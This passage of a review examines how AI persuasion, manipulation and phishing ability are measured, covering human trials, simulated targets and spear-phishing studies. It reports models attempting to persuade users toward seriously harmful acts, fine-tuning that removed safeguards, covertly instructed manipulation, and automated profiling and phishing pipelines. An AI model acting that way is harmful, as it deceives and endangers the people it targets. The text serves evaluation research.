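| Small action | A person signs a petition or gives away part of a £1 bonus | Whether they would do something costlier |
| Consequential action | A person changes their vote or hands over their savings | Whether they would have done it anyway, unless there is a control group |

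Most early research used the measures near the top of this table. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of models with human persuaders from studies available by May 2025. Ten measured attitudes or ratings, one measured intentions, and only one measured behavior, which was following advice in a quiz. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of a message may overstate its effect, because people give socially desirable answers or respond to a hypothetical situation. They found practically no overall difference between models and humans, but the newest model in their data was Claude 3.7, and later experiments have found a clear advantage for AI.

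### Grading replies from a forum

Until April 2025, OpenAI used ratings to help judge how risky its models' persuasive abilities were. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* describes the test. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich team later ran its experiment, and had its models write their own replies to the posts. Human evaluators then read a post with a human or model reply and graded the reply from 1 to 5.

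OpenAI used 3,000 of these grades to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen model reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one. The chance was about 80–90% for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. OpenAI classed o3-mini as a medium risk for persuasion and said clearly superhuman performance would mean a score well above the 95th percentile.

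A model's reply can get a higher grade than a forum reply without changing anyone's mind. The evaluators hadn't written the posts and may already have disagreed with them. In one of OpenAI's examples, the poster argues that guests should take off their shoes. An evaluator who already disagreed could give the reply a 5 without changing her opinion. The percentile also doesn't show the size of the difference. If every model reply scored 4 and every human reply scored 3, the model would be at the 100th percentile even if none of the replies had convinced a reader.

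The forum's own deltas would have been a better label, but the models' replies never appeared there, so no poster could award them one.

The test is no longer in use. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion outside the process the company uses to track severe risks from new models. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate its models' persuasive abilities.

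### Expert persuaders and stated attitudes

An evaluator gets closer to measuring real influence by asking the people who received the argument what they now think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare AI with skilled humans. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

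Ordinary online workers raised agreement by 4.7 points more than the control chat. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, received about eight hours' pay for preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's effect was still 4.6 points larger than theirs. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was 4.1 points smaller than the AI's.

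Because each persuader talked to several people, the researchers could also estimate each one's average effect. None of the 318 estimates for human persuaders exceeded the AI's. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which could hide an exceptional human, so the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Three human persuaders then scored significantly above the AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

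The AI's lead depended on writing longer messages faster than the debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The result is good evidence that AI beats experts in text chats, but a poor basis for predicting who would win face to face, where nobody can deliver a long message almost instantly.

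The timing of the second rating matters even more. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 replied. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

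Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained after ten months. The other 11 points could be real persuasion that faded or could partly be politeness, and the follow-up can't separate the two. An evaluator who measured only on the first day would report an effect nearly seven times as large as an evaluator who waited ten months would.

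### Small actions with invented choices

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, followed their attitude questions with opportunities to act. Participants in the policy part could agree to sign a petition and donate some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance part, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a £1 bonus on their choice. In the health part, they chose between two supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. (Amounts in the United States and India were similar or adapted to local currency.)

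The charities, funds and supplements did not exist. Participants had to stay in the browser window so that they couldn't look them up, and the researchers told them the truth at the end. The table compares people who read cards with those who talked to the model that was given a goal but not told to manipulate. The percentages come from the study's published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Model |
|---|---|---|
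| Policy: changed sides | 31.5% | 45.7% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35.2% | 62.3% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46.3% | 40.7% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% |

In policy and finance, the model's advantage was much smaller for actions than for opinions, and its advantage in donations could have been due to chance. The rows aren't fully comparable, because everybody could act but only people who started on the opposite side could switch. The design also ties actions to opinions, because participants saw a petition that matched their final view and so could sign one for the model's side only if they ended up agreeing with it.

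Inventing the choices protects participants from real losses and ensures that they have no earlier experience of the options. It may also make participants easier to sway. Someone who has just heard of a fund gives up little by switching to another, so the 62.3% figure may overstate how much the model could change a person's view of their own pension.

The study also tested whether manipulative techniques work. A third group talked to a model explicitly instructed to use techniques such as appealing to fear or creating false urgency. A language model judged the policy conversations and found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of this model's responses, compared with 8.8% for the model without the instructions. Yet 175 of 1,193 people donated after talking to the instructed model, and 174 of 1,192 after talking to the uninstructed one. Because people were randomly assigned to a model,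 this is good evidence that the extra cues had little effect on donations. The instructions did make a difference in the health part, where 55% of people switched supplements with them and 41% without.

The researchers also looked for links between cues and outcomes. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations are much weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the cues within a conversation. A model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, and that resistance would explain both the appeal and the failure to persuade. The cue counts are also uncertain, because the judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a deliberately difficult set.

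### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments and assigned each person one of eight existing petitions from real organisations, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. People rated their support, chatted with an AI for about seven minutes, and rated it again. The AI had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

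The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. A signature is easier to interpret than a rating because it is an action. It still isn't a label for persuasion, since some signers would have signed anyway.

The first experiment also included actions that took money or effort, and the effects on these were smaller. People gave the organisation about 8 pence more from their bonus. They could also raise money for it by clicking a button up to 100 times, and the conversation added 2.3 clicks on average. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty.

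#### Whether attitudes predict signing

In two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable correlation between a condition's average effect on support and its average effect on signing. The first experiment had 15 conditions, one for each pairing of five models with three kinds of persuasive prompt, and the correlation was 0.05. The second compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Researchers could compare persuasive methods with attitude questions alone if the conversations that change attitudes most also produce the most signatures, but these results provide no clear evidence that they do.

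Both correlations rest on very few data points, 15 for the first and eight for the second. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, respectively. These results rule out a near-perfect relationship but are compatible with a fairly strong one.

The conditions also differed little in how many signatures they produced. In the second experiment, the weakest strategy raised signing by 16.2 points and the strongest by 23.7. When true effects are this close, random error makes up more of the differences between them, which makes any correlation harder to detect. If the eight strategies had been equally good, the researchers' test statistic would have averaged about 7, but it was 22.4. That suggests roughly a third of the spread was noise, which would weaken a real correlation without erasing it.

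Comparing types of prompt gives better evidence, because each comparison uses hundreds or thousands of people instead of a handful of averages. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but signing rose by about the same amount (12 points with the facts and 13 with the other prompts). In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, so an evaluator who ranked strategies by attitude change could have judged the one that produced the fewest signatures to be the most dangerous.

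Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. The researchers checked whether this was because supporters' ratings were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this couldn't explain the pattern. An evaluation that measures only attitudes would largely miss an AI's ability to mobilise people who already agree, such as someone who rates a tree-protection petition 6 out of 7 but has never got round to signing it.

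#### Real money, and the decisions nobody has tested

The fourth experiment in the contest with experts measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Each participant talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or to an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

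These experiments go no further than the third row of the table. A signature takes a minute, and the largest possible donation in the canvassers' test was £1. Both teams led by Hackenburg say that results may differ when more is at stake. Effects on higher-stakes choices could be much smaller, because people think harder about them, but the effects could also matter more, since even a one-point change in how people vote can decide a close election. Votes are secret, so researchers would usually have to rely on how people say they voted.

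All of these participants were also paid for their attention. Outside a study, most people would close the chat long before seven minutes were up, and the effects above don't account for people who would never start one.

### Awards from people who didn't know they were in a study

The University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment on r/ChangeMyView obtained the label that OpenAI's test lacked, because the forum's posters could award its AI replies a "delta", which marks a reply that changed their view. The posters had also chosen their own topics and were not paid to read the replies.

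The setting was more realistic than in any of the other studies, but a delta is still a stated attitude. The people who award deltas have publicly invited others to change their minds, which makes them unlike most voters. A delta can also mark a small change of view, and a poster who has read 20 replies may give it to the one that best expressed a point that several of them made.

*Can AI Change Your View?* also reports on a third randomly assigned kind of reply, written by a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. These replies earned a delta only 9% of the time, about half as often as the generic and personalised replies, so training on successful examples apparently didn't help.

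The comparison with humans has weaknesses besides the lack of random assignment. The system drafted 16 replies to each post and a model chose the best through a knockout tournament, whereas the human success rate of 3% averages over everyone who left a top-level comment, including people who gave it little thought. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with individual users, and the personalised replies ranked in the 98th percentile among the forum's most successful persuaders. But those users' records came from the previous year and from posts they had chosen to answer.

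The AI's measured success rate may also be too high because the researchers discarded posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061 posts on which the AI accounts had commented. People may have been more likely to delete posts after unproductive discussions. In the extreme case where no deleted post would have earned the AI a delta and deletions were equally common for each kind of reply, the success rate of the personalised replies would fall from 18% to about 8%.

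A randomly chosen set of posts with no AI reply would have shown whether the AI changed minds that would otherwise have stayed the same. If a post attracts 20 human replies and each has an independent 3% chance of earning a delta, about 46% of posters would award at least one without an AI reply. Some of the AI's deltas may have come from these people, who would have changed their minds anyway.

The secrecy produced natural reactions, but without a control group the researchers couldn't show how much the AI had influenced anyone. The university said the results would not be published, so outsiders have only a short abstract to judge them by and can't examine the deletions. The users were deceived about who was talking to them, yet the resulting evidence is weaker than that from the petition study, whose participants had agreed to take part.

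A forum could run a better version openly. Members would agree to receive AI replies at unannounced times over the next year, and the forum would randomly choose which of their posts got one. Participants would know they were in a study, and they might be more relaxed about AI than other members. But after a few months most would probably stop wondering whether an AI wrote each reply, and the posts that got no AI reply would show how often participants changed their minds without one.

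## Replacing human targets with simulated ones

None of the experiments on volunteers involved trying to persuade anyone to join a terrorist group, and no ethics board would allow one that did. Human studies are also slow and expensive, even on safe topics. Many evaluators therefore use a language model to simulate the target.

The evaluator prompts the model with a persona, such as a 52-year-old part-time nurse with an agreeable personality, and a starting belief, such as mild opposition to a universal basic income. The model then reads a message or chats with the persuader, and the evaluator asks for its new belief and treats the change as the effect of the message or chat. The test exposes no human to manipulation and is easy to repeat on a large scale. For example, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) paired 13 models with the same simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, producing 13,000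 conversations.

To draw conclusions about people from a test on simulated targets, the evaluator has to assume that the simulated change matches the human one in direction, size and cause. Cause matters because a simulator that predicts the effects of one set of messages correctly, but for the wrong reasons, may fail to predict the effects of the next set.

A text-only simulation can also miss some of how real targets behave. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which simulates scams with models on both sides, cautions that real targets may react emotionally or do something outside the chat, such as phoning their bank. The persuader may also behave differently in a simulation. Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people found more manipulative cues in synthetic dialogues than in real ones.

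### Pairing 391 people with simulated counterparts

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (July 2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues tested the assumption person by person. They asked 391 UK adults about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 to 2, read three comments from r/ChangeMyView, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

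Six models then simulated each participant. The prompt contained the same comments, the person's real starting rating and familiarity with the topic, and their demographic and personality details. The table compares the final ratings.

| Model | Average difference (human minus simulated) | Average size of the error for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
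| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama had a statistically clear average bias. GPT-5 Mini came closest to the human average but had the second-largest errors for individuals. A hypothetical example with four people who all start at −1 shows how both can be true.

| Person | Human rating afterwards | Simulated rating afterwards | Human minus simulated |
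|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| **Average** | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The simulated average matches the real average exactly, but the simulation is wrong about every person, by 1.5 points on average. It predicts no change for the only person the message convinced, and a change for everyone else.

The example exaggerates a pattern that Pohl and colleagues found in all six models. People often kept their original rating, but when they changed it, they tended to change it by more than the models did. The models made small changes more often. This is a serious flaw for research on misuse, because a terrorist recruiter needs to convert a few people completely, and a simulator that spreads the same total change across everyone in small amounts will miss those conversions.

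Errors in the simulation also cancelled between groups. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form, such as "There should be no Universal Basic Income." Human participants' support for a basic income fell by similar amounts under the two wordings, 0.43 and 0.36 points. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the participants, support fell by 0.54 points under one wording and 0.05 under the other.

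The models did worst on cause, where their rankings of the comments were essentially unrelated to those of the people they simulated, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. This was partly because people disagreed about which comments were convincing, so no single ranking could have matched most of them. But the models ranked the same comments highest whichever persona they had, so the personas did little to reproduce the differences between readers.

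All these results depend on giving the model the person's real starting rating. When the researchers supplied the persona but withheld that rating, all six models invented starting views with too few strong opinions, and the final ratings they based on those views were clearly biased. When the researchers supplied the real rating, removing the persona's demographic and personality details made no consistent difference in the three models they checked.

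Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, got similar results when 12 models played "digital twins" of 341 people in a study of political beliefs. The best model's starting views correlated at only 0.31 with those of its human counterparts. After seeing other people's answers, 11 of the 12 models moved towards them more consistently than the humans had.

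An evaluator who needs real starting views has to survey real people, which gives up some of the savings. Long conversations are also harder to simulate, because the simulated belief after one message becomes the starting belief for the next. Pohl and colleagues expect errors to build up this way, which they call "simulation drift", but they tested only a single step.

### Replies that did or didn't change a mind

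A month later, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared simulated targets with people who had said publicly whether a reply changed their view. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from an older collection of r/ChangeMyView discussions. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta from the post's author, the forum's mark for a changed view. Eight models played the author and judged each reply separately.

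The models' agreement with the real authors, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because exactly half the replies had succeeded, these values mean the models were right 54–59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The models had similar overall error rates but made different kinds of errors. The table is calculated from the published error rates for two models, one of which also judged the replies as an outside observer.

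| Simulated target | Successful replies it rejected | Unsuccessful replies it accepted | All replies it found persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real authors | – | – | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.7, playing the author | 61.8% | 26.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the author | 16.0% | 75.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 76.4% | 17.2% | 20.4% |

An evaluator would conclude that a third of these replies work using the first model, and four-fifths using the second. Asking the second model what the author would think, instead of telling it to be the author, lowers its estimate from four-fifths to one-fifth. A success rate from a simulated target can therefore depend more on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt than on the messages.

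The deltas are imperfect labels, partly because an author who changed their mind only after further discussion counts as unpersuaded by the first reply. The models also knew nothing about the authors beyond their posts. Human judges would make mistakes under these conditions too, so the models shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with the deltas. But noisy labels can't explain why the same model accepts 80% of the replies in one role and 20% in another.

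Chen and colleagues also found that replies that brought in material from outside the original post did better with people, while replies that stayed close to it did better with models. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the human authors, so agreement among several simulators is weak evidence that they are right.

### A simulator with explicit beliefs

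One response is to calculate the simulated target's change in belief instead of asking a language model to report its own. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* does this in PersuasionTrace, a framework that records a target's belief after every message. The simulated target's beliefs form a Bayesian network, a set of statements connected by probabilities. For example, the belief that "social media are making people stupid" may depend partly on the belief that short videos reduce attention spans.

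When a message arrives, a language model splits it into at most five claims and rates which beliefs each claim bears on and how strongly. A formula then updates the network, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. In the simplest case, a claim that supports a belief multiplies the odds of that belief by

1 + f × u, with u = 2 × (s − 0.5),

where s is how clearly the claim supports the persuader's side, from 0 to 1, and f is its force, which depends on its relevance and on whether its style suits this target. If f is 0.5 and s is 0.9, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4, and a belief held with 40% confidence goes up to 48%. The change then spreads to the connected beliefs.

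This simulator scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary prompted models. Another language model, GPT-5.4, gave these scores after reading each conversation along with the target's changing beliefs. The scores measure how believable a conversation is. A sceptic can seem perfectly human whether they hold firm or give in, so a high score doesn't show that a real person would respond the same way to the same arguments.

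The researchers also ran a test that comes closer to measuring prediction. They started each simulator from the beliefs of real participants and compared the results with those of people who had begun with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both kinds of prompted model. The network had led by about 17 points in human-likeness, but its error here was less than 2% lower. The test covered one statement and 76 human conversations, and the researchers treat it as a pilot.

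The network's advantage is clearer with bad arguments. The researchers wrote a "naive" persuader that only repeats either that the statement is true or that it is false. In one conversation, it raised an ordinary prompted model's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's real arguments had barely changed it. Among six persuaders ranked by how far they moved each simulator, the naive one came first or second with the two kinds of prompted model and last with the network. Nobody tested the naive persuader on people, but it seems very unlikely to outperform most leading models, so the prompted targets' rankings are probably wrong.

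That doesn't establish that the network's ranking is right. GPT-5 was the persuader in all the human conversations, so there is no evidence of how closely the network would match people's reactions to a different persuader. One reason for doubt is that one of the network's three personality types responds only to appeals to the speaker's credibility, whereas among the human participants such appeals were associated with smaller changes of mind. A persuader that kept citing its own credentials might therefore do better against the simulator than against people, and a developer who trained a persuader on the simulator could end up rewarding that behavior. Having volunteers talk to the same six persuaders would show whether the network ranks them correctly.

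### Counting attempts instead of changed minds

Evaluators can avoid relying on a simulated target's beliefs by measuring what the persuader does. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which counts a message as an attempt if it appears to aim at shaping someone's beliefs or actions, whether or not it succeeds. The labels are then judgements about the message itself, so they don't depend on whether a simulated target really changed its mind.

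The evaluation covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to murder. The model under test is told to persuade a user of a claim. Another model plays the user, who disagrees at first. After each message, a third model decides whether the message was an attempt to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals.

Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the automatic judge agreed with their majority 84% of the time, or 77% on the most harmful topics. They deliberately included many unusual cases, so agreement on typical messages is probably higher. The judge could not reliably grade how hard a model was trying. It was right about 2% of the time on a 100-level scale, so the evaluation records only whether the model made an attempt.

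The simulated user still affects the result, but much less than in tests of belief change. It only has to give the persuader something to answer, so it matters less whether it changes its mind as a person would. As the persuader, GPT-4o tried to persuade on the most harmful topics 64% of the time when GPT-4o also played the user, and 71% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

The evaluation found a gap that ordinary safety tests had missed. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with seriously harmful acts, but tried to persuade the user to commit them in 59 of 100 cases. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on these topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, though its rate varied with the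 settings, from about 90% with little reasoning to 25% with a lot. Evaluators therefore need to test the settings that users will have.

A model's willingness to attempt persuasion differs from its success at persuading. Suppose one model attempts persuasion in 90% of harmful requests and convinces one person in 1,000, while another attempts it in 5% and convinces one in 50. Over 10,000 requests, the first would convince 9 people and the second 10, although the first makes 18 times as many attempts. Attempt rates alone can't show how many people each model would convince, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ethically measure the success rate on such topics.

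A near-zero rate of persuasion attempts is more informative than a high one, because a model that never tries will convince nobody, however persuasive it could be. But this protection lasts only as long as the model's safeguards. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, the model attempted persuasion in 93–100% of cases across five kinds of extreme harm.

Counting manipulative tactics doesn't supply the missing success rate either. In Yue and colleagues' simulated conversations, the more manipulative the assistant was, the less the simulated user resisted (correlation −0.89). *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a relationship in 1,035 people who had asked a chatbot for everyday advice, many of them unaware that it had a hidden aim. Scores from four published methods of detecting manipulation did not track how much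 people's beliefs changed. The strong relationship in the simulation may therefore reflect how language models play and judge a manipulated user.

### Which uses the evidence supports

Simulated targets are well suited to screening models for things they shouldn't do. If a model tries to recruit a simulated user to a terrorist group, its safeguards have failed whether or not the user is realistic. Simulated targets are also useful for comparing models, because every model can face the same user with the same problem. Yue and colleagues compared 13 models this way and found that four were markedly more manipulative than the rest, at least with the type of user they simulated. An evaluator should still repeat the comparison with a different simulated user, since models may respond differently to someone who argues back.

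The evidence doesn't support using simulated targets to estimate how many people a model would persuade, which people are most vulnerable or which of two persuaders is more effective. Simulated targets would help little even in choosing promising messages for a later human trial. In Chen and colleagues' test, 59% of the replies that GLM-4.7 classed as persuasive had actually changed the author's mind, compared with 50% of replies picked at random.

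Models do better when they can read a real person's side of the conversation. Leading models read the chats from Shen and colleagues' study and predicted how much each person's belief had changed. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3–0.5, though some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it. At best, such predictions account for about a quarter of the variation in belief change between people. They might help a researcher choose which conversations to examine first, but human participants would still need to have the conversations and report their beliefs afterwards.

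## Testing the choice and deception of targets

An evaluator can learn little from simulated targets about which real people would fall for a scam. Suppose a scammer has 10,000 email addresses and uses a language model to decide whom to write to and what to say. This targeting combines three abilities, each with a different correct answer: compiling an accurate profile of each person, choosing the people most likely to fall for the scam, and writing each of them a message that works better than a generic one.

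| Ability | What the correct answer would be | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling a profile | The facts about a person that are publicly available | The person can confirm facts, but nobody has a full list of what is online |
| Choosing who is susceptible | How each person on the list would respond to the scam | Nobody beforehand, and afterwards only for people who received it |
| Tailoring a message | Whether a person responds to this message but would have ignored a plainer one | Nobody for one person, though a trial can estimate an average |

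An evaluator who only counts how many people an automated system deceives can't tell which of the three it does well.

### Checking a profile

Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the email to its recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searches the web for a person, writes a profile and uses it to write an email. The researchers scored the profiles themselves and judged that 88% contained correct and sufficient information, 8% described the right person but had little useful information, and 4% described somebody else. At most 51 participants had a profile, so the 4% is one or two people.

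The tool also started with the affiliation and field that participants had given when they signed up, which made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common.

A researcher can usually tell whether a web page is about the right person, but that person would know better whether the page is out of date. The check also can't detect omissions. A profile that lists a woman's department and two of her papers may be enough to write an email, even if it misses a public dispute with her landlord that a scammer would find far more useful. The 88% is therefore closer to precision than to recall, since measuring recall would require a list of everything the tool could have found.

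Kim, Song and colleagues had such a list for one narrow task in *When LLMs Go Online*. They asked AI agents to collect the names of students in computer science laboratories and used the lists on the professors' web pages as the answer key. A GPT-4o agent that could navigate websites reached 99% precision and recall.

Without a complete list of computer science professors at the ten universities, human annotators checked each name the agents returned. The GPT-4o agent found 570 correct names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no web access, produced 1,384 names, of which 795 were correct. The GPT-4o agent must therefore have missed at least 225 professors, which checking its answers alone would not have shown. Comparing several systems gives a minimum number of omissions even when the full list is unknown.

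Kim and colleagues also asked 60 people to judge emails that models had written about them. Among academic researchers, the share who said an email contained no accurate information ranged from 0% to 12.1%, depending on the type of email. Among other professionals it reached 40.7%, even when the model could search the web. Heiding and colleagues recruited around universities, so their 88% probably overstates how well the same tool would profile a plumber or a shop assistant.

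### Three tests of tailored messages

The largest trial of tailored emails is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues worked with a German university's regular phishing training. The table compares their trial with the other two studies.

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 101, mostly students | 7,741 university employees | 60 researchers and other professionals |
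| Recruitment | Volunteered for $5 | Included automatically | Volunteered for about $7.50 |
| Consent | Yes, but to a cover story | None, and no way to opt out | Yes |
| What they expected | Targeted marketing emails | A phishing exercise within weeks | AI-written emails to evaluate |
| Comparison message | Modified spam | A password reset or a staff survey | Emails written without web search |
| Outcome | Clicked a link | Clicked a link | Said they would click a link |

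Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. The click rate was 12% (3 of 26 people) for the control email, 54% (13 of 24) for an email written by human experts, 54% (14 of 26) for fully automated AI emails and 56% (14 of 25) for AI emails that a person could correct.

The gap between the AI emails and the control is too large to be due to chance. But the control was a spam email that the researchers toned down until email programs stopped blocking it, and a different control could have produced a different gap. The tie with the experts is much less certain, because the groups were so small that the automated emails could be anywhere from about 28 percentage points worse than the experts' email to 27 points better. The experts also wrote a single email, an offer of research jobs, for their whole group. Their 54% measures how well that email worked, and experts who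 researched each recipient might have done better.

The cover story may have raised the click rates. Participants had described their field for a study and expected marketing emails based on it, so an email about their own research was close to what they had agreed to receive. But some may never have seen the email. Only 60 of the 101 were active, meaning that they claimed their payment within a week or clicked, so the researchers suggest that the true rates could be higher. Leaving out the other 41 would overcorrect, though, because clicking was one of the two ways to count as active.

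#### Where the 2.74 comes from

Czybik and colleagues report that personalised emails drew 2.74 times as many clicks as generic ones. Recipients clicked on 354 of 3,276 delivered personalised emails (10.8%), including 99 that a researcher had written by hand, and on 144 of 3,653 generic ones (3.9%).

The personalised and generic groups contain different kinds of people. The system could personalise an email only if it found public information about the recipient, so employees without any received only generic emails. They made up 85% of the generic group, and 3.6% of them clicked on generic emails, compared with 5.9% of employees with public information.

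A fairer comparison uses only employees with public information, because the researchers randomly chose which of them got generic emails. In this group, 10.4% clicked on AI-written personalised emails and 5.9% on generic ones, a ratio of 1.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.5. (The paper gives 10.0% for the AI-written emails because it divides by all emails sent, including those that never arrived.) Personalisation still appears to increase clicks, but by much less than the headline figure.

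Even the 1.8 may not be entirely due to personalisation. The personalised emails mostly offered things like conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones asked staff to reset a password or fill in a survey, and staff had seen similar password emails in earlier training. To isolate the effect of personalisation, an evaluator would have to send everybody the same offer and vary only the personal details.

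The trial also shows why profiles and messages need separate tests. The researchers divided the employees with public information into thirds by the length of their profiles. In the third with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on the AI's personalised emails and 5.5% on generic ones, so personalisation made little or no difference. In the other two-thirds, personalisation roughly doubled the click rate, from 6.0% to 12.4%. Czybik and colleagues found that when the model had more information, it paraphrased more and strayed from the facts it had. A system that compiled fuller profiles could therefore have sent worse emails.

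The 99 expert-written emails drew clicks from 24.2% of recipients, more than twice the rate for the AI emails. In the smaller trial, AI and experts had tied. The trials' designs differ enough to explain this. In the larger trial, an expert wrote to each person individually, and the AI emails came from small models running on the researchers' own hardware. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, and compared its emails with a single expert email sent to multiple people. Neither trial tested a model comparable to current ones.

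#### Answers in a survey

Kim and colleagues showed each participant seven emails written for that person's own address and asked what they would do with each. The study didn't deliver any emails, so what the paper calls click rates are the shares of people who said they would click. For general-purpose emails, letting the model search the web raised this share from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o and from 21.7% to 26.7% for Claude. The highest share, 46.7%, came from emails by Claude that claimed to be from a different institution. Because the survey included no genuine emails, it can't show whether people who said they would click were deceived or would click on most work emails.

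Each study is useful only for comparing its own groups. An average of the AI emails' results (54%, 10% and 27%) would not describe any real population, because one group expected tailored marketing, another had just received a warning not to click, and the third was filling in a questionnaire. Pooling the ratios to each study's comparison message wouldn't help either, because the same AI email can have a higher ratio against clumsy spam than against a good generic email.

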